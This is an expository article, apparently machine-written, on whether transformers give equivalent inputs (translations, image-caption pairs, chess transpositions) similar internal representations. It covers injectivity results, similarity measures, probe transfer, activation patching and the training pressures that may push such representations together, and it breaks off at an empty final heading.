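# Does training make neural networks represent equivalent inputs alike?

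## Equivalent inputs and what a network does with them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. It takes an input such as a sentence or an image, computes a list of numbers from it, then another list from that one, and so on until it produces an output. Each intermediate list is a representation of the input. Different inputs can describe the same situation, as an English sentence and its French translation do. A network may compute nearly the same representation for both, or it may compute two unrelated ones and in effect process each language separately.

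Which of these happens depends on training, although developers often do not train for it directly. A network that represents the two sentences alike can apply what it learned from English examples to French, while one that represents them separately may have to learn the same thing twice. A network can also fail in the opposite way. If it gives the same representation to two situations that call for different answers, no later step in the computation can recover the difference.

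### How a network turns text into vectors

Software first cuts a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), for example, uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers. At this stage the vector for "dog" is the same in every sentence, apart from a component that marks the word's position.

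Context comes in layer by layer. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each transformer layer as two additions to the vector at each position. An attention step gathers information from the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, and adds it in. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector by itself and adds the result. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

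$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}) + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $X_{\leq i}^{l-1}$ stands for the incoming vectors at all positions up to $i$, and $x_i^{\text{mid},l}$ for the vector after the attention step. A few layers in, the vector at "asleep" in "The dog is asleep" can carry the information that the sleeper is a dog. These vectors are the representations, also called hidden states or activations. Each token has one at every layer, so comparing two sentences requires picking a layer and a position, or averaging over positions.

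After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training by next-token prediction means running the network over a very large body of text and adjusting the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Multiplied together, these predictions give the probability of a whole text. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

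$$P(abc) = P(a) \cdot P(b \mid a) \cdot P(c \mid ab)$$

No term in this objective rewards the network for giving a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Where the vectors end up similar, this is a by-product of learning to predict.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a much smaller dataset and often for a new task. It can also test which inputs the network represents alike. If two inputs have the same representation at some layer, fine-tuning the layers above it on one input changes the outputs for both identically.

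Transformers are used for computer vision as well as language, as *Entropy-Lens* (2025) notes. They process images much as they process text, usually with small square patches of the image in place of tokens.

### Three pairs of inputs

Three examples will recur.

- **A sentence and its translation:** "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "Le chien dort sur le canapé".
- **A photograph and its caption:** a picture of that dog, and the words "A dog asleep on a sofa".
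- **One chess position by two move orders:** the opening 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Nf6, and the opening 1. c4 e6 2. Nc3 Nf6 3. d4 d5. Each player makes the same three moves in both games, in a different order, and the pieces end up on the same squares. Chess players call this a transposition.

The two sentences have no words in common, and the photograph is a grid of colour values. The chess games differ much less on the surface, since they consist of the same six moves. With these games, the problem depends on how the input is written. A program that receives a diagram of the resulting board gets the same input for both games, while a network that receives the list of moves gets two different inputs and has to infer that they lead to the same position.

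### Equivalence depends on the question

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, supply a convenient notation. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs and $\Phi$ a set of states. A map $\phi: \mathcal{X} \to \Phi$ assigns a state to each input. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent when

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x').$$

One test case is Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 by 8 board. An input is a list of moves, and its state is the board that results. Two lists are equivalent if they produce the same board, so the map from inputs to states sorts all inputs into classes, one for each state.

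How $\phi$ sorts inputs depends on the question. If the question is "what happened?", $\phi$ maps the English and French sentences to the same state, in which a dog is asleep on a sofa. If the question is "which language is this?", it maps them to different states. Neither map is more correct, and a chatbot needs both because it has to understand a French question and also reply in French.

Even for the chess pair, equivalence depends on the question asked. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, two positions are the same when the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves agree. The last condition covers castling rights and en passant captures, which depend on earlier moves and which a diagram of the pieces does not show. The two openings meet all three conditions, since White is to move, no king or rook has moved, and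 no pawn can capture en passant. But FIDE also lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a pawn move or a capture. In the game that began 1. d4, both players have just moved a knight, so the count is one. In the game that began 1. c4, both have just moved a pawn, so the count is zero. The two games are therefore equivalent if the question is which moves are legal, but not if it is how soon a player could claim a draw.

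The photograph and its caption both identify the animal on the sofa, but the caption omits the sofa's colour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat images and texts as different projections of one underlying world. Their mathematical argument strictly holds only if each projection is one-to-one, so that the observation determines the event. They acknowledge that real captions and pictures don't meet this condition, and give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a thought that is easy to write and hard to photograph. A picture and its caption are therefore equivalent only for questions that the caption is detailed enough to answer.

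So it makes little sense to ask whether a network treats equivalent inputs alike before choosing $\phi$. The map can range from giving each input its own state, so that no two are equivalent, to giving all inputs the same state, so that all are equivalent. The interesting maps lie between these extremes, and the task or the researcher determines which one to use.

### Merging, under-merging and over-merging

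A network merges equivalent inputs when it gives them the same or nearly the same representation, or uses their representations in the same way. It under-merges when it treats equivalent inputs as different, and over-merges when it treats inputs as the same although they differ in a way that matters for the question.

Write $f(x)$ for all the vectors that a network computes for $x$ at some layer. If $f(x) = f(x')$ exactly, the layers above cannot distinguish the two inputs for any task. A multilingual model that merged an English sentence and its French translation this completely could not continue each one in its own language. Researchers report only partial merging. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same core features active in each. A feature is a pattern inside the network that corresponds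 to a concept, in this case smallness or oppositeness. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), a study of models trained on different mixtures of languages, found nearly identical representations across languages. It also found that decoding into a particular language emerges in the later layers and relies in part on a small set of features for language. On this evidence, a network can represent the two sentences alike for one purpose and differently for another.

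Near-sameness is weaker than exact sameness, because a later layer can amplify a small difference until it determines the output. Nearness also doesn't divide inputs into separate classes, since $x$ can be near $x'$, and $x'$ near $x''$, while $x$ and $x''$ are far apart.

A small example shows why neither error means much by itself. Adding a second event to the translation pair gives four sentences, which say that the dog is asleep or that the dog is barking, each in English and in French. Of the six pairs they form, two are equivalent for the question "what happened?" and four are not. Here is how four imaginary networks would do.

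| What the network merges | Equivalent pairs merged (of 2) | Non-equivalent pairs merged (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences in the same language | 0 | 2 |
| Sentences about the same event | 2 | 0 |

The network that merges everything gives every input the same vector. It has learned nothing, but it never under-merges, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only compared translations with each other. The network that merges nothing never over-merges, so it would pass a test that only checked whether it can tell events apart. Both columns are needed to identify the network that merges by event. The network that merges by language makes both errors, though it would be flawless at identifying which language an input is in.

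Vafa and colleagues turn this two-sided check into an experiment. They fine-tune a network on many small artificial datasets in which each state gets the label 0 or 1 at random, and then look at its predictions for other inputs. A network *respects state* if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and it *distinguishes state* if the predictions for inputs with different states typically don't match consistently. They point out that a network that gives every input the same prediction scores high on respecting state but low on distinguishing it.

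One of their Othello results shows that either score can mislead on its own. The result is for a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. Both scores run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. Training on next-move prediction raised the network's score for respecting the board from 0.228, at random weights, to 0.632, but lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.990 to 0.797. The trained network treated more move lists alike, both when they led to the same board and when they led to different boards.

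The same two errors matter for rational choice. Preferences are supposed to rank situations, so a ranking of options should depend on $x$ only through $\phi(x)$. An agent that ranks A over B under one description, and B over A under another description of the same two options, is ranking descriptions rather than situations, and whoever words the choice can settle the outcome. Psychologists call such a reversal a framing effect, although it counts as incoherent only if the two descriptions really are equivalent. If over-merging leaves an agent unable to tell A from B, the agent has no basis for preferring either, even when it would otherwise care about the difference.

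### One network, or two

Whether one network merges equivalent inputs is easily confused with the different question of whether two separately trained networks come to resemble each other. For merging, we compare $f(x)$ with $f(x')$, two outputs of the same function, while for resemblance between networks we compare two whole functions $f$ and $g$, each of which assigns a vector to every input.

Comparing representations between networks requires an extra assumption. If one network uses vectors of 768 numbers and another uses vectors of 4,096, asking whether $f(x)$ equals $g(x)$ is meaningless. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers therefore compare the structure each network induces on a shared set of inputs, such as which inputs are neighbours. They add that the result depends on which changes to the vectors are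 assumed to leave the representation the same. Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes nearly all the numbers but none of the distances, and most people would say the representation is the same. Stretching the space along one axis changes the distances too, and whether the representation is still the same is less obvious.

Either property can hold without the other. If a network sorts sentences by language and ignores the events they describe, a copy with all its vectors rotated will agree with it perfectly about which inputs are neighbours, but neither network will merge a sentence with its translation. Two networks can also both merge translations perfectly and still disagree about which other sentences are similar. One might place a sentence about a sleeping dog next to one about a sleeping cat, while the other places it next to one about a barking dog.

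Confusion is most likely with the photograph and its caption. Huh and colleagues compare vision models, which receive only images, with language models, which receive only the captions. They measure whether images that lie close together in a vision model's representations have captions that lie close together in a language model's. Agreement supports their conjecture, the platonic representation hypothesis, that separately trained networks are converging on a shared model of reality. It does not show that any single network represents an image and its caption alike, because no network in the comparison received both. Testing that requires giving both to a model that accepts images and text, and examining its internal representations. Convergence is still indirectly relevant, because if a network trained only on images and a network trained only on text represent the same situations as similar,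 a plausible explanation is that each has learned something about the situations themselves, beyond the form of the input.

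## Degrees of sameness inside a network and how they are measured

A network can treat two equivalent inputs as the same in at least five senses. In the strictest sense, it computes identical vectors for both, and in the loosest, it only produces the same output for both. Between these, the two vectors may be close together, the inputs may have matching neighbours, or the network may encode their shared content along the same directions. These three middle senses have no firm order, because a network can have matching neighbours without shared directions, or the reverse.

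### Identical vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never end up with the same vector in a transformer, even though several steps inside it can discard information. For example, one common normalisation step subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, so two vectors that differ by the same constant in every entry come out equal.

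Their theorem concerns the vector at the last token in the final layer, from which the network predicts the next token. Write $\mathbf{r}(s; \theta)$ for this vector, where $s$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem states that if the initial weights are random and training runs for any finite number of steps $T$, then with probability one

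$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s; \theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s'; \theta_T).$$

The proof starts by holding two prompts fixed and treating the weights as the variable. A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and a few other smooth operations, and each of these is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Combinations of real-analytic functions are real-analytic too. So the squared distance between the two vectors,

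$$h(\theta) = \lVert \mathbf{r}(s; \theta) - \mathbf{r}(s'; \theta) \rVert^2,$$

is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. If a network had a single weight $\theta$ and computed $\theta$ for one prompt and $\theta^2$ for the other, the prompts would collide only at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$.

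One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass this token's vector straight through separate them. If they differ earlier, part of an attention step can be set to make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy information about the token there.

Developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so they have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and their collision sets together still have no volume. The starting weights therefore almost surely separate all prompts at once.

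Training could still undo this if it moved the weights onto the collision set. One step of gradient descent is the map

$$\varphi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size, which the theorem takes to be between 0 and 1. This map is real-analytic as well. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes, is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the map can bend or stretch a region of weights but cannot flatten it. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, and the probability of a collision remains zero.

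This argument holds whatever the training data contain. Training on translated text will not make the vectors for "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "Le chien dort sur le canapé" identical, and training on chess games will not do so for the two move orders. A randomly initialised network is injective too. Exact sameness is therefore the wrong test of whether training merges equivalent inputs, and any merging must take one of the looser forms.

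### Collision tests and the limits of the proof

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, which gives about 5 billion pairs, and counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its last-token vectors was below $10^{-6}$. They found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions, although even this test covers a tiny share of possible prompts.

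They then used injectivity to recover prompts from representations. A transformer's vector at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. If the earlier tokens are known, a program can try candidates for the next token until one reproduces the observed vector, and then move on to the next position. The program needs a layer's vectors at every position, not just the last position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. So even if the vectors for a sentence and its translation become very similar, each set still contains the exact wording of its own sentence.

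The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that the guarantee may fail when developers cap the size of updates or train with low-precision arithmetic. It also places ReLU, a popular activation function whose graph has a corner, slightly outside the formal scope. A developer can always build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

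Coarse enough rounding can give different prompts identical vectors. Von Strauss ran Llama and Qwen models in 16-bit arithmetic on prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts and found no identical last-token vectors, even after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per entry. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per entry, produced 1,713 identical pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly in its deeper layers. He explains the difference by proving that a distortion cannot make two vectors equal if it moves each of them by less than half the smallest distance between any two. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical vectors when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but a network with coarse weights can still compute finely graded vectors.

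### Nearby vectors

Two distinct vectors can be so close that the difference has no practical effect. They can also be far apart in a direction that later layers barely respond to. Suppose a later step computes the dot product $w \cdot f(x)$ for some weight vector $w$. Then

$$w \cdot f(x) - w \cdot f(x') = w \cdot \big(f(x) - f(x')\big),$$

which is zero whenever the difference between the representations is perpendicular to $w$. Injectivity allows for this at any single step, however large the difference is.

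The most common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Unlike ordinary distance, it ignores the vectors' lengths, which matters when comparing layers. Von Strauss found that the vectors get longer with depth, and that the distances between prompts are roughly stable once he divides them by the average length. Nikolaou and colleagues found that these distances typically increase with depth, but this may reflect the longer vectors rather than the network pulling prompts apart.

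He also tracked these relative distances while training a small GPT-2 model from scratch. For the most tightly packed 1% of prompts, the distance to the nearest other prompt stayed at about 0.2 times the average vector length, with no systematic drift. Training did not bring prompts closer together in general, but the result doesn't show what happens to equivalent inputs, because his prompts were film reviews and web pages that he did not pair by meaning.

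A high cosine similarity can be misleading. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are opposite, with a cosine of −1. Adding the same offset $(0, 10)$ to both gives $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$, whose cosine is

$$\frac{-1 + 100}{101} \approx 0.98.$$

If all of a network's vectors share a large common component, every pair of sentences will have a high cosine similarity, even unrelated ones. Subtracting the average vector removes this component and brings the cosine in this example back to −1. A cosine of 0.98 between a sentence and its translation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for unrelated sentences.

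### Matching neighbourhoods

Geometric similarity compares how two sets of representations are arranged. For example, English sentences and their French translations are geometrically similar if the English sentences are positioned relative to one another in the same way as the French ones, even if the sentences are not near their translations. The two sets may come from one network or from two.

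Suppose a network represented each sentence by a single number. The table gives made-up values for five English sentences and their French translations, together with each sentence's two nearest neighbours in the same language.

| Sentence | English value | French value | Two nearest in English | Two nearest in French | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | 0 | 50 | cat asleep, dog barking | dog barking, cat asleep | 2 |
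| The cat is asleep | 1 | 53 | dog asleep, dog barking | dog barking, dog asleep | 2 |
| The dog is barking | 3 | 51 | cat asleep, dog asleep | dog asleep, cat asleep | 2 |
| The train is late | 8 | 60 | bus late, dog barking | bus late, cat asleep | 1 |
| The bus is late | 10 | 58 | train late, dog barking | train late, cat asleep | 1 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. With $N$ items, and with $\mathcal{N}_A^k(n)$ and $\mathcal{N}_B^k(n)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $n$ in sets $A$ and $B$,

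$$\text{mKNN}_k(A, B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}_A^k(n) \cap \mathcal{N}_B^k(n) \rvert}{k}.$$

Here $N = 5$ and $k = 2$, so the score is $(2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.8$. Two unrelated arrangements would score $k/(N-1) = 0.5$ on average, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The score also depends on $k$. With $k = 1$, only the train and the bus keep their nearest neighbour, and the score drops to 0.4, against 0.25 by chance. Studies normally use many more items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up as $k = 10$ with 1,024 items, where the chance level is about 0.01, and shows that scores at a fixed $k$ fall as the collection grows.

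Information Imbalance uses ranks in place of a cut-off. It takes each item's nearest neighbour in one set and looks up how high that neighbour ranks in the other. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, define it as

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n, j_A(n)\big),$$

where $j_A(n)$ is the nearest neighbour of item $n$ in $A$, and $r_B(n, j)$ is the rank of item $j$ among the neighbours of $n$ in $B$, with 1 for the nearest. Low values mean high similarity. In the example, the English nearest neighbours of the three animal sentences each rank second in French, and those of the two vehicle sentences rank first. The ranks add up to 8, so $\Delta = 2 \times 8 / 25 = 0.64$. Unrelated arrangements give about 1. A perfect match gives $2/N$, which is 0.4 for five items and close to zero for thousands.

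The measure depends on direction. Suppose $B$ is a coarser version of $A$ that gives all sentences about dogs nearly the same vector. Nearest neighbours in $A$ will be near each other in $B$, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is low. But the nearest neighbour in $B$ could be any of the dog sentences, including one that is far away in $A$, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is higher. Doshi and colleagues average the two directions in their main results, which simplifies comparisons but hides this asymmetry.

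Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all distances into account instead of only the shortest ones. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per item, holding the item's vector in each set, after subtracting the average row. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent calculation lists the dot products between all pairs of items in each set, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result runs from 0 to 1. For the five sentences it is $69.2^2 / 77.2^2 \approx 0.80$, which matches the mutual nearest-neighbour score only by coincidence.

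CKA mostly reflects the large gap between animals and vehicles, while the neighbour-based measures also respond to the order within each group, so the measures can disagree on the same data. Raw CKA also gives higher values for unrelated representations when the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this.

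### Shared coordinates

Two arrangements can be geometrically similar without being merged. In the example, the English and French arrangements are substantially similar by all three measures, but no sentence is close to its translation. "The dog is asleep" has the value 0 in English and 50 in French, so the English version is closer to the English sentence about a late bus than to its French translation.

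This matters when another part of the network has to use these numbers. Suppose it learns from the English sentences that values below 5.5 mean an animal and values above 5.5 mean a vehicle. The rule then classifies all five French sentences as vehicles and gets three wrong. These representations lack what Doshi and colleagues call alignment. Two sets of representations are aligned if they encode shared information along the same directions, so that a readout fitted on one also works on the other.

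An offset between languages is the easiest kind of misalignment to repair. The English values average 4.4 and the French ones 54.4. Subtracting each language's average moves the cut-off to 1.1, which sorts all ten sentences correctly. A rotation is harder to repair. Suppose the French vector for every sentence is the English vector turned by a rotation $R$. Since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, the mutual nearest-neighbour score and CKA are both 1, and Information Imbalance takes its best value. Suppose also that the English vector is $(1, 0)$ for sentences about animals and $(-1, 0)$ for sentences about vehicles, so a readout that takes the first coordinate separates them. If $R$ is a quarter turn, the French vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the same readout gives zero for both. Anything trained to use the English vectors would have to be retrained for the French ones,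 even though they contain the same information.

The standard test for alignment is probe transfer. Researchers pick a property that sentences in both English and French can have, such as being about an animal. They train a linear probe to predict it from the English representations, then test the probe on the French ones without changing it. Doshi and colleagues ran this test on transformers trained on two artificial languages. When no training text mixed the languages, their representations became geometrically similar, but the probes did not transfer well, even with more data.

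A transfer score needs to be compared with the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on French. If the French probe works on French but one trained on English fails, the two languages encode the property differently. If both fail, a linear probe can't read the property in French at all, and the test does not show whether the languages are aligned.

Injectivity also limits what a successful probe can show. Since the representations determine the input exactly, a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle extract any property of the text, even from a network with random weights, by computing the property itself. This is a reason to use simple linear probes and to compare the trained network with an untrained one. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is easy to extract, and the network might not use it.

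### The same effect on the output

A network can respond to two inputs alike even if their internal vectors have little in common, for instance if it has learned separate routes to the same answer. The most direct measure compares its output probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions over the next token after the two inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

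The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, which never happens, for the same reason that vectors never coincide. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that extends the injectivity theorem from the last hidden vector to the output distribution, under the same assumptions. So a language model will assign at least slightly different probabilities after the two chess openings, even though the legal moves are the same. The size of the divergence and whether it changes the answer matter more than whether it is zero.

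Comparing outputs does not reveal whether the network reached them through a shared representation. Activation patching tests this by intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves the vector at a chosen layer and position. They then run it on a second input, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and observe how the output changes.

The expected next word after the French prompt "Le contraire de « petit » est" is "grand". A researcher could patch in a vector from the English prompt "The opposite of 'small' is". If the two representations are interchangeable at that point, the output should remain "grand". But it would also remain the same if the later layers did not use the patched position, or recovered the meaning from other positions. So the researcher also patches in a vector from "The opposite of 'hot' is". If the network then outputs "froid", French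 for "cold", the English vector has carried a concept into the French computation, and the later layers have used it as they would a French one. An output of "cold" would suggest that the vector also carried the choice of language.

A successful patch is stronger evidence of merging than a similarity score or a probe because it shows how the network uses a representation, but the evidence applies only to the chosen layer and position. A patched run also combines vectors that might never occur together in normal use, so a patch could fail because the intervention disrupted the network.

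### Layers, positions and comparison pairs

The choice of layer affects all these measures. In the first layers, a vector mostly reflects the token at its own position, so two unrelated sentences that end in a full stop can have very similar last-token vectors. In the last layers, the vector has to determine the next word in a particular language. Doshi and colleagues found that similarity between translations is typically low at both ends of the network and highest in the middle, so the same network can seem to represent translations alike or differently depending on the layer. Reporting only the best layer also introduces bias. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 pairs, and as Gröger and colleagues point out, the maximum of many scores tends to be high even when the representations are unrelated.

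The result also depends on which token positions are used. A sentence and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens, and their words don't match one to one. Nikolaou and colleagues use the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt. Doshi and colleagues average over all tokens, which avoids relying on a single position but can hide word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so their averages are identical before the network adds information about position and context. A researcher who compared those averages would mistake an effect of averaging for the network merging two sentences with different meanings.

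A score for equivalent pairs means little without other pairs to compare it with. Unrelated pairs show the default score, which is high if all the representations share a common offset. But equivalent pairs can beat this default without being recognized as equivalent. The English sentence about the sleeping dog and its French translation could be closer than average just because both are about animals. A stricter test compares equivalent pairs with minimally different pairs, which share nearly all their wording but describe different situations, such as "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "The dog is not asleep on the sofa". Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.60 for unrelated sentences, 0.85 for translations and 0.95 for the sentence and its negation. The translations are well above the default, but the network still places the sentence closer to its negation than to its translation.

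Chess openings allow a clean version of this test. In the opening 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Nf6, changing White's third move to Nf3 alters only one of the six moves but leads to a different position. The transposed game, 1. c4 e6 2. Nc3 Nf6 3. d4 d5, reaches the original position with a different move in each of the six places. A network that represents games by the written sequence of moves will put the original closer to the game with one changed move, while a network that represents them by the position reached should put it closer to the transposed game.

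## What in ordinary training pushes equivalent inputs together

Next-token prediction directly penalises over-merging, but it penalises under-merging only indirectly, if at all. To see why, take one context $x$. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true probability that token $y$ comes next, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the network's prediction. The average loss on this context is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

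The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the next token is, and training cannot change it. Wang (2026) notes in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that minimising the loss therefore means minimising the divergence. The divergence is zero only when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

If a network gives the same final vector to two contexts that require different predictions, it outputs the same probabilities for both, so at least one prediction is wrong and the loss goes up. When two contexts require the same prediction, the outputs have to agree, but the loss is the same whether the network computes them through one shared representation or in two unrelated ways.

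The final vector, $h$, is a partial exception. The network multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Two vectors produce identical probabilities only if all their scores differ by the same constant. When there are far more tokens than dimensions, this generally happens only if the vectors are equal. A network that predicted perfectly would therefore have to give the same final vector to all contexts with the same next-token probabilities. Real networks predict imperfectly, and injectivity rules out exact equality, so the final vectors for such contexts can still differ in directions that barely affect the scores. The lower layers are even less constrained, since a network could in principle process every context separately and merge the results only at the end.

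### Predictive equivalence

Prediction comes with its own answer to the question of which inputs are equivalent. Two inputs are predictively equivalent if every continuation is equally probable after both:

$$P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x').$$

Physicists use the same relation to study time series. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) defines two pasts as causally equivalent if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future. Each class of equivalent pasts is called a causal state.

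The central results are in *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999), which shows that the causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique. A statistic is any function of the past, and it is sufficient if it predicts the future as well as the whole past does. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it, so that it retains nothing superfluous. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the result in terms of sorting pasts into groups. Apart from cases with probability zero, a sorting that keeps all the predictive information may split a causal state into several groups, but it cannot put pasts from two causal states into one group.

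A perfect predictor must distinguish at least the causal states, but it can also distinguish inputs that belong to the same causal state. Something besides the loss has to push a network from a sufficient representation towards a minimal one.

The two chess openings are nearly predictively equivalent, since the same moves are legal after both, but a player's choice of move order may hint at what that player will do next. The English sentence and its French translation are not predictively equivalent, since each usually continues in its own language. A good predictor could still represent their shared content the same way, but predictive equivalence between whole inputs would not explain why.

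Having the same next-token probabilities is also a weaker condition than predictive equivalence, because two stories can both make "the" the likely next word and still end differently. A transformer that represented both stories identically at this point would lose information it needs later, although it may recover that information from vectors at other positions.

### Compression, weight decay and noise

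One candidate for the missing pressure is a limit on how much information a representation can carry. The information bottleneck, which is based on this idea, trades off how much information a representation keeps about its input against how much it keeps about the quantity to be predicted. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto developed it for deep networks.

Let $Z$ be the representation of an input $X$, and $Y$ the quantity to predict. Let $N$ be a nuisance, meaning something that changes the input but is independent of $Y$, such as the order of moves when only the position matters. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $Z$ is sufficient for $Y$, then

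$$I(Z;N) \leq I(Z;X) - I(X;Y).$$

The proof starts from the fact that $Z$ depends on $N$ and $Y$ only through $X$, so $Z$ has at least as much information about $X$ as about $N$ and $Y$ together. That joint information equals $I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y \mid N)$. Because $N$ and $Y$ are independent, the second term is at least $I(Z;Y)$, which equals $I(X;Y)$ for a sufficient representation. Rearranging gives the inequality $I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y)$.

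The right-hand side is the surplus, the information the representation keeps beyond what the task requires. If training reduces the surplus to zero, the representation contains no information about the nuisance, and inputs that differ only in the nuisance become indistinguishable.

Injectivity is a problem for this argument because, without noise, it keeps $I(Z;X)$ at its maximum in every layer. The surplus can shrink only if noise blurs the vectors or the weights. Dropout blurs the vectors during training by setting random entries to zero. Gradient descent adds noise to the weights because it estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. This noise may erase distinctions that depend on finely balanced weights. But noise removes distinctions because they are weak, so it can also remove ones that matter.

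Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, can pull the vectors for equivalent contexts together. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which each context's vector can take any value and a penalty on squared length stands in for weight decay. Suppose two contexts occur equally often and have the same next-token probabilities. With the output matrix fixed, both vectors minimise the same function, the prediction loss plus $\lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$. This function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, which both vectors reach. Without the penalty, the vectors could differ in any way that doesn't change the predictions, because such differences wouldn't raise the loss.

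Their main result is that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the vectors for two contexts that allow the same *set* of next tokens converge in direction, even if the tokens' probabilities differ between the contexts. A token that never follows a context should get probability zero, which requires an ever larger gap between its score and those of the possible tokens. The part of the vector that separates possible from impossible tokens therefore grows without limit, while the part that encodes the possible tokens' relative frequencies stays bounded. Cosine similarity then approaches 1, although the network still predicts the frequencies correctly.

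Zhao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was almost at its theoretical minimum. The small scale and long training make the predicted pattern more likely to appear. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but large language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

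### Reusing what the network has learned

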